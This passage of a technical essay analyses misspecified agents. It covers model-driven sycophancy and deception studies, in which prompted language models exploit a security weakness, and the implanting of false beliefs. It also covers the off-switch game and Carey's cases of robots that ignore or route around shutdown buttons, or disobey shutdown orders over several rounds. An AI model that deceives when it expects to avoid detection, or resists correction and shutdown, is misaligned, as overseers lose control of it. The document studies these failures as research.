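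Pessimistic beliefs can't always reproduce the choices an agent makes by hedging, either. With λ at 1, the coin agent doesn't bet because it judges each bet by that bet's own worst case. If the designer stored the worst case for tails, a 0.83 chance of heads, as the agent's belief, the agent would bet on heads. It would then lose an average of 0.2 a round if its original model, with a 0.4 chance of heads, was right.

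An agent can keep pessimism out of its beliefs and still have inaccurate beliefs. Lanzani's coin agent would report a 0.4 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.6. But it could also report the number it uses to set λ, which measures how badly its models have fit. An overseer who saw both figures would know not to rely on the 0.4.

### Overwork under a misread tax schedule

A Bayesian taxpayer who mistakes a rising tax rate for a flat one works too much. Lanzani's Proposition 3 shows that concern about misspecification reduces how much such a taxpayer works.

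The proposition covers an agent that chooses how much effort, a, to make. The cost of effort, C(a), rises ever more steeply. The average return per unit of effort falls as effort increases, but the agent thinks it is constant. The agent learns the average return at its current level of effort and assumes that another unit would bring the same. That unit would actually bring less, because working more also lowers the return on all the earlier units. The agent therefore settles on too much effort.

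Suppose the agent thinks the return varies by chance, following a normal distribution with mean r and variance σ². The multiplier rule then values effort at

r·a − C(a) − λσ²a²/2.

The last term is a penalty for the agent's uncertainty about the return on its effort. Effort multiplies this uncertain return, so doubling the effort quadruples the penalty. The agent can reduce its exposure by working less.

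In Lanzani's numerical example, the taxpayer can earn 1 or 2 units. The random part of the tax rate has a variance of 1, but the taxpayer's model gives it a variance of 2. This mismatch amounts to about 0.1 nats, so λ is about 1 when c is 0.1. (Lanzani's text gives c as 10, but its calculation uses a λ of about 1.)

| Current income | Flat rate the taxpayer infers | Bayesian value of earning 1 | Bayesian value of earning 2 | Value of earning 1 with λ = 1 | Value of earning 2 with λ = 1 |
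|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.50 | −3.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.25 | −2.90 |

The Bayesian taxpayer prefers to earn 2 units whichever rate they infer. The concerned taxpayer always prefers to earn 1, which is the better choice, but still believes in a flat rate.

The taxpayer in the example improves only because of a second, unrelated mistake. They misjudge how much their tax bill varies by chance, and this makes them cautious. A taxpayer who always earns the same income sees only one average rate, which a flat-rate model can match exactly. If they also had the right variance, their model would fit perfectly, λ would fall to zero, and they would go on overworking.

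The correction may also stop in the wrong place, because Proposition 3 guarantees only that the concerned agent does no more than the Bayesian. If the taxpayer could choose not to work, for a payoff of 0, they would prefer that to earning 1 unit when λ is 1, and would give up 0.75.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that doesn't realize its own output lowers the market price. It produces too much, and concern that its model is wrong leads it to produce less.

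Lanzani finds support for the tax example in survey data. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, paid people for accurate forecasts of the US federal income tax schedule. They estimated that 43 percent of people treat the schedule as a straight line based on their own average tax rate. Lanzani reports that about 20 percent fewer people act on this belief than hold it, as one would expect if people partly distrust their own models. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's data also fit another reading, in which everyone holds the belief but responds to it weakly. Neither reading shows that distrust is the cause, since people may ignore taxes or be unable to change their working hours.

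### A bias that caution makes worse

The same rule can make an agent worse off if its bias already makes it too timid. Lanzani's example is a buyer who treats related quantities as independent, a bias called correlation neglect. The buyer makes a bid and buys at that price if it is at least as high as the seller's asking price. Sellers ask more for better goods, but the buyer thinks the asking price is unrelated to quality.

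Suppose sellers ask 2 or 5 equally often, and an item is worth 1 or 11 to the buyer equally often. Four in five items with an asking price of 2 are worth 1, and four in five with an asking price of 5 are worth 11. After each round, the buyer sees both the asking price and the item's value, even if they didn't buy it.

| Bid | Actual average gain | Gain the Bayesian buyer expects | Value to the concerned buyer (c = 0.1) |
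|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −3.6 |

The Bayesian buyer bids 2, although the best bid is 5, because they expect to get good items as often at the low price as at the high one. The buyer's model misses the correlation, an error of about 0.19 nats per round, so a concerned buyer with c = 0.1 has a λ of about 1.9. This concerned buyer bids zero because that is the only bid whose result doesn't depend on the faulty model, and so leaves the market and gains nothing.

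An agent can tell from poor fit that its model is wrong, but not which way the model has biased it. Lanzani's rule always moves the agent toward actions that expose it less to what it doesn't understand. This helps a taxpayer whose wrong model leads him to work too much, but it harms a buyer whose wrong model leads him to bid too little.

### Engineering the agent's beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* proposes restricting what an agent can believe, which builds the caution into its beliefs. Xu and colleagues call this "Subjective Model Engineering" and contrast it with adjusting the agent's rewards.

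Xu and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy shows why better rewards may not be enough. The agent assumes that if flattery wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose flattery wins approval 60 percent of the time and honesty 80 percent. An agent that flatters sees 60 percent, concludes that honesty would get only 40 percent, and keeps flattering. If flattery instead wins approval 30 percent of the time and honesty 40 percent, the agent tries flattery, sees 30 percent and expects 70 percent from honesty. It then tries honesty, sees 40 percent and switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that this agent is sure to end up honest only if honesty wins approval more than half the time and flattery less than half. With a correct model, honesty would only need to win approval more often than flattery.

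Their model of deception is about risk. An honest action always pays V_H. A deceptive action pays more, V_S, if it succeeds, and less, V_F, if someone catches the agent. If the agent puts the chance of getting caught at θ, deception is worth (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F, which equals V_H when

θ = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

The agent deceives if it thinks the risk is below this critical value and stays honest if it thinks the risk is higher. With payoffs of 10 for successful deception, 5 for honesty and −10 for failure, the critical risk is 5/20, or 0.25. If the true risk is 0.4, deception is worth 2 on average, which is less than the 5 for honesty, so an agent with an accurate belief would be honest.

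Xu and colleagues let the agent consider only a limited range of risks. If it experiments with deception, it ends up believing the value in that range closest to the truth.

| Agent | Risks it can believe in | What it can think deception is worth (honesty pays 5) | Long-run behavior when the true risk is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.05 to 0.15 | 7 to 9 | Deceives |
| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | −2 to 8 | Honesty is stable, but the theorem doesn't rule out deception |
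| Structurally pessimistic | 0.3 to 0.9 | −8 to 4 | Is honest |

The overconfident agent is in the same position as the coin agent. People catch it deceiving them 40 percent of the time, but it can't believe the risk is above 15 percent, so it keeps expecting 7 and getting 2. The pessimistic agent never deceives, because even under its most optimistic belief, deception is worth 4.

Xu and colleagues describe the conflicted agent's honesty as brittle. While the agent is honest, it learns nothing about the risk of getting caught, so a belief that deception is safe could survive. This may overstate the danger for an agent that remembers everything. A Bayesian agent that kept returning to deception would eventually learn that the risk was 0.4, stop, and see nothing afterward to change its mind. By their general theorem, any behavior that persists must belong to a certain set, but behaviors in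 the set aren't guaranteed to persist. A forgetful agent, however, could lose the evidence that had made it stop.

### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Instead of retraining the models, they showed each one a record of its last ten choices and rewards at every step.

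In the sycophancy experiment, users stated false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. The researchers varied how often each response earned a reward, testing 100 combinations of reward rates with ten 50-step runs each. As predicted, the models were reliably honest only when honesty earned a reward more than half the time and flattery less than half. When both rewards were rare, the models often switched back and forth. A simpler rule that requires no model of what users want could explain much of this pattern. An agent that repeats a response after a reward and switches after getting none would also stick with frequently rewarded responses and alternate between rarely rewarded ones.

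The deception experiment is more relevant to engineered beliefs. The model could exploit a security weakness, which paid 100 if it succeeded and −100 if the system caught it, or report the weakness for a sure 10. The critical risk was therefore 0.45. The researchers set the true risk at 11 levels from 0 to 1, ran each condition ten times for 50 steps, and measured how often the model chose to exploit in the last 20 steps. Three prompts were meant to create the three types of agent:

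- The overconfident agent was a "Red Team hacker" who put the risk below 10 percent and rarely changed this estimate, even after failures.
- The conflicted agent was to use the failure rate it had observed, adjusted to stay between 10 and 60 percent.
- The pessimistic agent was a "cautious Security Researcher" who put the risk above 90 percent and whose highest priority was safety.

The models exploited the weakness nearly every time with the overconfident prompt, even when failure was almost certain, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when there was no risk. The conflicted agents exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was above 0.45. This may be because the record covers only ten steps, so after ten reports in a row it no longer includes any of the model's failures.

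Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents' built-in beliefs determined their behavior. But the prompts also gave the models roles and goals. A model told that safety is its highest priority might choose the safe action without estimating the risk. The overconfident prompt told models to rarely change their minds after failures, so those that ignored failures were following instructions. The pessimistic agents were almost perfectly honest, but this does little to show whether their beliefs could withstand contrary evidence, because a model that never exploits the weakness never sees evidence that doing so is safe.

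Changing the payoffs could help separate these explanations. If the payoff for reporting were −99 instead of 10, the critical risk would rise to 99.5 percent. A model that estimated the risk at 95 percent and maximized only its payoff should exploit the weakness, while one that was following an instruction to be safe should still report it. The researchers could also test the risk estimate and the safety instruction in separate prompts.

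Other work suggests that a prompt can change what a model does without giving it a lasting belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct accept 24 false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. They compared this with fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

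Both methods changed the model's behavior in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the prompted model often abandoned the false fact when the researchers told it to answer from common sense or had another model argue against the fact. The fine-tuned model usually kept the false fact unless it contradicted basic knowledge, as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers that try to distinguish statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. Standard probes classified many prompted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller Llama model, identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning.

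Slocum and colleagues didn't study beliefs about risk, and they caution that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. Still, their prompted models would have passed a test based only on behavior in ordinary tasks, which is the kind of test Xu and colleagues used. The deception experiment shows that prompts can make models act as the theory predicts, but not that the models held the relevant beliefs or that a model with such beliefs couldn't give them up.

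### Is a deliberate error worth installing?

Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to make an agent's beliefs pessimistic without using prompts. A designer could give the agent a separate risk assessor that can't output a probability below a fixed minimum. The designer could also include many more examples of failure and caution in the training data. Or researchers could find the part of a neural network that represents the chance of getting caught and alter it so that it can't represent a low chance.

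Pessimism is appealing because the agent would stay honest even when nobody was watching. Rewards can't easily achieve this, because a reward that favors honesty in training may favor deception in a new situation. A pessimistic agent also never has to learn from experience that deception is risky, which matters if the first deception could do lasting damage.

But once an ordinary agent has learned the true risk, the floor changes its choice only when the floor is false. In the example with a critical risk of 0.25, an agent that knows the true risk is 0.4 is honest without the floor. If the true risk is 0.1, deception is worth 8 and an accurate agent would deceive. The pessimistic agent stays honest because it can't believe the risk is below 0.3, which is a mistake by its own payoffs. People would welcome this mistake because those payoffs leave out the harm deception does to them. The designer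 is therefore using a false belief to make up for a defect in the agent's goals.

The belief also has to be more extreme when the agent has more to gain. If the reward for successful deception were 100 instead of 10, the critical risk would rise from 0.25 to about 0.86, and an agent with a floor of 0.3 could deceive again. A designer who doesn't know what temptations the agent will face would have to set the floor close to 1.

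False beliefs can affect other work too. Suppose a bank asks the agent how often its controls catch fraud, and the true answer is 5 percent. An agent that can't represent a detection rate below 30 percent will report at least six times the true rate. The same belief that makes the agent pessimistic about its own chances of deceiving people makes it too optimistic about the bank's security. And if the agent were also pessimistic about its overseer's judgment, it might be less willing to accept correction.

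The separate risk assessor could avoid much of this by giving overseers its best estimate and applying the floor only to the number the planner uses. If the true risk were 0.1 and the floor 0.3, the agent would honestly report 0.1 but plan as if the risk were 0.3. Xu and colleagues' argument supports a stronger restriction, since an agent that has the accurate estimate might find a way around the floor. That worry is reasonable for a capable agent, but it also applies to an installed belief if the agent can work out the truth from other evidence.

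Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to think that training could make an agent believe detection is nearly certain. They report that fine-tuning became more effective in larger models and still worked when the models knew about the technique. But they also found that the least plausible beliefs were the most fragile. An agent would find near-certain detection least plausible where monitoring is obviously weak, which is also where the designer would most need the agent to believe in it.

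## Why uncertainty about its goals can make an agent defer

The agents described so far doubt their world models but take their goals as given. Almost any goal gives an agent that is sure of it a reason to stop people from switching it off, because the agent can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

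Russell helped propose a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which describes a robot whose goal is to do what a human wants, but which is unsure what that is. When the human reaches for its off switch, the robot takes this as evidence that it was about to do something the human didn't want. Cohen and Hutter's agent also hands decisions to a person, its mentor, but it does so because the mentor might earn more reward, and it knows from the start that its goal is reward.

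### The off-switch game

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

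Both players receive the same payoff, since the robot's only aim is to benefit the human.

Suppose U is 2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. If the human always decides correctly, they allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot therefore waits, even though it is 80 percent sure that the human wants the action.

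In general, a human who never errs turns a payoff of U into the larger of U and 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Subtracting each alternative separately gives

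Δ = min{ E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)] }.

The first term is the expected loss the robot avoids by waiting instead of acting, and the second is the expected gain it keeps by waiting instead of switching itself off. In the example they are 0.6 and 1.6, so Δ is 0.6. Δ is zero only if the robot is certain that the action does no harm or certain that it does no good, and in either case it can do just as well without asking. If it gives any probability to both a gain and a loss, waiting is strictly better.

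Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision maker worse off on average. They also explain that AI researchers had often ignored uncertainty about goals because an agent that can't learn more about its reward can replace all the possible rewards with their average and behave exactly as before. A robot that knew only that the action was worth 1.0 on average would act. The off switch changes this because the robot can learn from the human's decision whether U is positive.

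For the robot to defer, it must understand that the human's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that lightning had a 20 percent chance of switching the robot off while it waited, regardless of what the action was worth. Waiting would then be worth only 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 for acting at once, so the robot would do better to act. A robot that thought of the human as another random hazard would bypass them for the same reason.

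### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. (This ε is an error rate, unrelated to the margin in Lanzani's standards.) Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 2 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 3 × ε = 1.6 − 2.2ε.

The value of deferring falls to 1.0, the value of acting, when the human's error rate ε is 0.6/2.2, or about 27 percent. If the human errs more often than that, the robot acts without permission because it believes this benefits the human.

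Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the error rate the robot tolerates depends on how sure it is that the action is good, as the next table shows for the same two payoffs.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Robot waits if the human's error rate is below | What it does otherwise |
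|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 40 percent | Switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 27 percent | Acts |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14 percent | Acts |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5 percent | Acts |

A robot that is 99 percent sure defers only to a human who is right at least 98.5 percent of the time, and one that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore study a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/k)), where a larger k means more random decisions. When k is 1, the human in the example wrongly stops the good action 12 percent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.38, so the robot still defers. It stops deferring when k reaches about 2.3, where the error rates are about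 30 and 21 percent.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the incentive has a simple form:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |m| · Pr(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. The first term is proportional to the robot's uncertainty and grows when the human's decisions respond more strongly to U. An override is a human decision that reverses what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is the robot's expected loss if overrides came at random, like the lightning.

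Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Suppose the robot can propose one of ten plans. One is worth 2, the others are worth −3, and the robot's evidence makes it 80 percent sure which is the good one. Proposing that plan to a perfect human, who would reject it if it were bad, is worth 1.6. If the designer has the robot ignore its evidence, it picks a plan at random, the human rejects nine out of ten proposals on average, and the value falls to 0.2. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own calculations, the robot is worth most when its uncertainty matches what its evidence justifies, and excess uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more options.

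### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human achieve a goal that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal definition. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state of the world and choose actions, and both receive the reward

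R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, but both know how probable each value of θ was at the start. In the off-switch game, θ is simply U.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behavior. A robot that adopted this goal as its own might watch its owner drink coffee every morning and learn to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot learns that the owner wants coffee and tries to provide it. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot.

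Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to the human and a paperclip 0.48, and the robot initially considers every split between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this would infer that staples were probably worth much more, about 0.75 each on average, and would make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This gain also gives the robot a reason to learn what the human values, which it does in the off-switch game by waiting for the human's decision.

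The players in such a game can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, without the rest of the history. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, though still hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used simple grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to a robot that serves several people, who may then have a reason to mislead it about what they want.

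### Later versions of the game

The original analysis relies on a normal distribution and one particular pattern of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both restrictions. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which lets them apply standard game theory to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability P that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

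P · r₊ · G − (1 − P) · (1 − r₋) · L.

(This follows their proof. The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋.)

Whether the robot defers depends on which kind of mistake the overseer tends to make. Suppose that, in the original example, a nervous overseer wrongly stops 40 percent of good actions but allows only 10 percent of bad ones. Waiting is worth 0.90, so the robot bypasses them. If a lax overseer stops only 10 percent of good actions but allows 40 percent of bad ones, waiting is worth 1.20 and the robot defers. The nervous overseer would prevent more harm, but the robot is less willing to defer to them because they also block more good actions.

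In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that nobody tries to minimize their own utility and that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human wants. The first objection makes little difference to the results, since a wrong choice between two options is always the worse one. The second is more serious, and in their version the human first sends the robot comparisons between options. In one example, the human compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate the human's tastes, then makes a new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets the human decide.

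| Robot's estimate of the human's tastes | If the human never errs | If the human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the robot is uncertain enough, given the human's errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but not sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when their calculations were approximate. They conclude that designers should avoid models that output only a best guess, as standard neural networks do. They count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is reasonable when the robot imposes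 a new recipe but less so when it keeps the old one.

The way developers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers of language models often show a person two answers and require them to pick the better one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that a person who finds the answers impossible to compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot would take this as a sign of error and have less reason to defer, so the paper proposes letting people say they can't choose. It also proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, which is a stronger measure than uncertainty.

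### What the argument assumes

The robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated. In the basic game, the robot's probabilities for U are correct, and in the signalling game both players know the prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. A robot that wrongly rules out harm sees no benefit in waiting, however harmful the action is.

The human's decision must also be informative, which requires knowing more than their own preferences, because U depends on what the action will do as well as on what the human wants. Someone deciding whether to allow a software patch may know exactly what they want from their computer but not what the patch will do to it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original game assumes the human knows everything the robot knows. Doubt about goals leads the robot to defer because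 the human has the information it is missing, but when the robot doubts its world model, the human may lack the relevant information too.

A robot has reason to ask for feedback only if asking loses less value than the feedback adds. With a human who errs 10 percent of the time, waiting in the original example is worth 1.38, so the robot asks only if asking reduces that value by less than 0.38. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, it should consult even a perfect human only if the reduction is below 0.03. Benavoli and colleagues find that if asking loses any value at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who is always right.

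Finally, there is only one decision, and the human's answer is the only new information the robot can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The single decision also leaves out much of what people want from an agent they can correct. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 framing of the problem also called for the agent to be honest with its programmers and to repair its safety measures if they broke. A robot that makes one proposal and then acts or shuts down never has to do these things.

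## Does deference survive when the agent's models are wrong?

A robot in the off-switch game waits because it expects to learn from the human's decision, and its own probabilities determine how much it expects to learn. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that an action is worth 2, when only 80 percent of such actions are worth 2 and the rest are worth −3. As calculated earlier, it then waits only if the human errs less than about 1.5 percent of the time. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, the robot estimates that waiting is worth 1.88 and acting is worth 1.95, so it acts. Under the correct probabilities, waiting is worth 1.49 and acting is worth 1.0.

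The robot would do no better if it asked the human but kept the final decision. After the human told it to stop, it would still be 84 percent sure that the action was good, value it at about 1.2, and go ahead. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses this kind of case to distinguish learning from deferring. An agent that maximizes expected utility is always willing to hear free information, but deferring also requires it to give up the option of ignoring what it hears. In his example, an assistant that is 90 percent sure its owner wants an expensive hotel stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent.

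The game was meant to free designers from writing down the right reward function, because an uncertain robot would let people correct it. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, the robot's deference depends on its prior over their preferences, and Neth thinks the right prior is presumably as hard to write down as the right reward function.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact threshold for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. If the human's decisions have randomness k, as in the last section, the robot defers only when

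|m| ≤ σ² / (2k).

When σ and k are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so a robot that expects a gain of 0.4 defers. If it underestimates σ as 0.8, the limit falls to 0.32 and it acts. The limit is proportional to the square of σ, so a robot that wrongly halves its estimate of σ defers over only a quarter of the original range.

Overconfidence can also lead the robot to treat a correction as evidence that the person making it is unreliable. Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to be careful, with an error rate of 1 percent, or careless, with an error rate of 30 percent. If the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is good and the human stops it, the robot becomes 94 percent sure that the human is careless and is still 95 percent sure that the action is good. If it had started out 80 percent sure that the action was good, it would have dropped to 42 percent and accepted the decision.

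### A sign error in the reward function

A robot can be suitably unsure about what people want and still ignore them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an assistance game in which the human recommends each action and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for these games.) The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, so it either gains 2 or loses 50, and a safe plan is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but in 90 percent of cases it has the right formula. In the other 10 percent, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ.

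The faulty robot thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. In the 5 percent of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, people lose 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and a series of repairs.

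| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Can the human get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky plan | No |
| Button that the robot may ignore | Ignores it | No |
| Robot that has to obey the button | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Goes around it | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the fault | No, the average is 0 |
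| Compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the button loses a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the button gains a little | Goes around it | No |

In the third design, the human recommends the safe plan and then orders a shutdown. A robot with the right formula takes the safe plan and earns 1 before the order matters. The faulty robot takes the risky plan, reaches the place where the button works, and has to stop there, earning 0.

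The compensation in the last two rows comes from Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference proposal. When the robot shuts down, it receives the reward it expected from carrying on, so it should have no reason to care about the button. In the version Carey tests, the compensation matches what the robot expects once it has reached the button. The robot will then avoid the button if doing so brings even a tiny advantage, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else. The designer could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent, but then its preferences wouldn't determine its choice. If it broke ties by deferring, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and would have little autonomy.

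Carey chose numbers that make the failure severe, so they don't indicate how often real systems would fail this way. They do show that the earlier theorems need the robot's uncertainty to include whatever is wrong. A robot that is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula containing it doesn't meet that requirement when the formula is wrong.

### Preferences the robot cannot represent

A robot may also lack the feature that explains what a person wants. Suppose its owner likes dim lights in the evening except when reading, which is 30 percent of the time. The robot has no concept of reading, so it considers only two hypotheses, that the owner always likes dim lights or never does. It assumes that the owner answers wrongly 10 percent of the time. Each evening it asks before dimming the lights. Dimming them is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −1 otherwise.

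After twenty typical evenings, the robot has received 14 approvals and 6 refusals. Each approval multiplies the odds in favor of "always" by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9, so the odds reach about 43 million to one. The robot now values dimming the lights immediately at 1 and asking first at 0.9, because it expects the owner to refuse by mistake one time in ten, so it stops asking. Its average result falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and it can interpret a complaint only as a mistake.

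A robot that defers only to learn what its owner wants has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Alignment researchers call this general problem "fully updated deference". It does little harm if the robot has learned the right preferences. But Bayes' rule makes the robot just as certain when every hypothesis on its list is wrong, as it did for the coin agent, and the owner's refusals can no longer change its beliefs.

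An unnecessary feature is less dangerous. If the robot also considered whether the owner's taste depended on rain, it would have to rule out more hypotheses and would keep asking questions longer than necessary, but it could still learn the truth if one of those hypotheses was correct. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters therefore have a reason to include it, although every added feature makes learning slower and harder to compute.

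With an error rate of 10 percent, the lighting robot would see six or more refusals in twenty only about 1 percent of the time, so its record is a warning that its model may be wrong. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard that checks for this kind of mismatch. As Carey describes it, the robot follows human instructions for an initial period, then checks how accurately its model would have predicted them. If the model did well, the robot starts making its own decisions; otherwise it defers permanently.

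Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the robot takes that action, it takes the bad version. During the initial period, the human always chooses the good version, and the robot sees its prediction confirmed every time. It passes the test and then repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good version were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then never shut down. A test of predictions can't detect an error that also affects how the robot records what it predicted.

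The robot can also be wrong about which choices the person had. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that an action is good, starts the action, and sees that nobody presses the off switch. If it assumes that a person who errs 10 percent of the time was standing by, it becomes 97 percent sure. But if the switch was out of reach, the robot learned nothing from the lack of a press and should still be 80 percent sure. At 97 percent, it defers only to people who err less than 4 percent of the time, so it would no longer defer to the person it assumed was standing by, who errs 10 percent of the time.

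### More than one round

The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up no future reward. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two actions, each worth 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robot proposes one of them in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but if it stays on and proposes the other, it has an even chance of earning 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds. It expects 49.5 from disobeying and 0 from shutting down.

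This robot disobeys even though its probabilities are right. The failure is milder than the one Carey describes, because the robot does not take the action that the human rejected. One repair is to let the human answer "wait", meaning that the proposal is bad but the robot should stay on. If the human orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth doing. That inference can be wrong if the robot's model of the human is incomplete, since the human may have wanted it off for a reason the model leaves out.

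Feedback also takes people's time, and an overconfident robot underestimates the value of that feedback. If each question took human time worth 0.05, a robot that was 99 percent sure of the good outcome would stop asking even a human who always answered correctly. But at the correct probability of 0.8, each answer would be worth 0.6. Over a thousand decisions, the robot would save 50 in human time and lose 600 by not asking.

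### When each side knows something the other does not

An agent with accurate probabilities may still not defer to a human who never reasons badly if the two have different information. Garber and colleagues show this with a robot that helps delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

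| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

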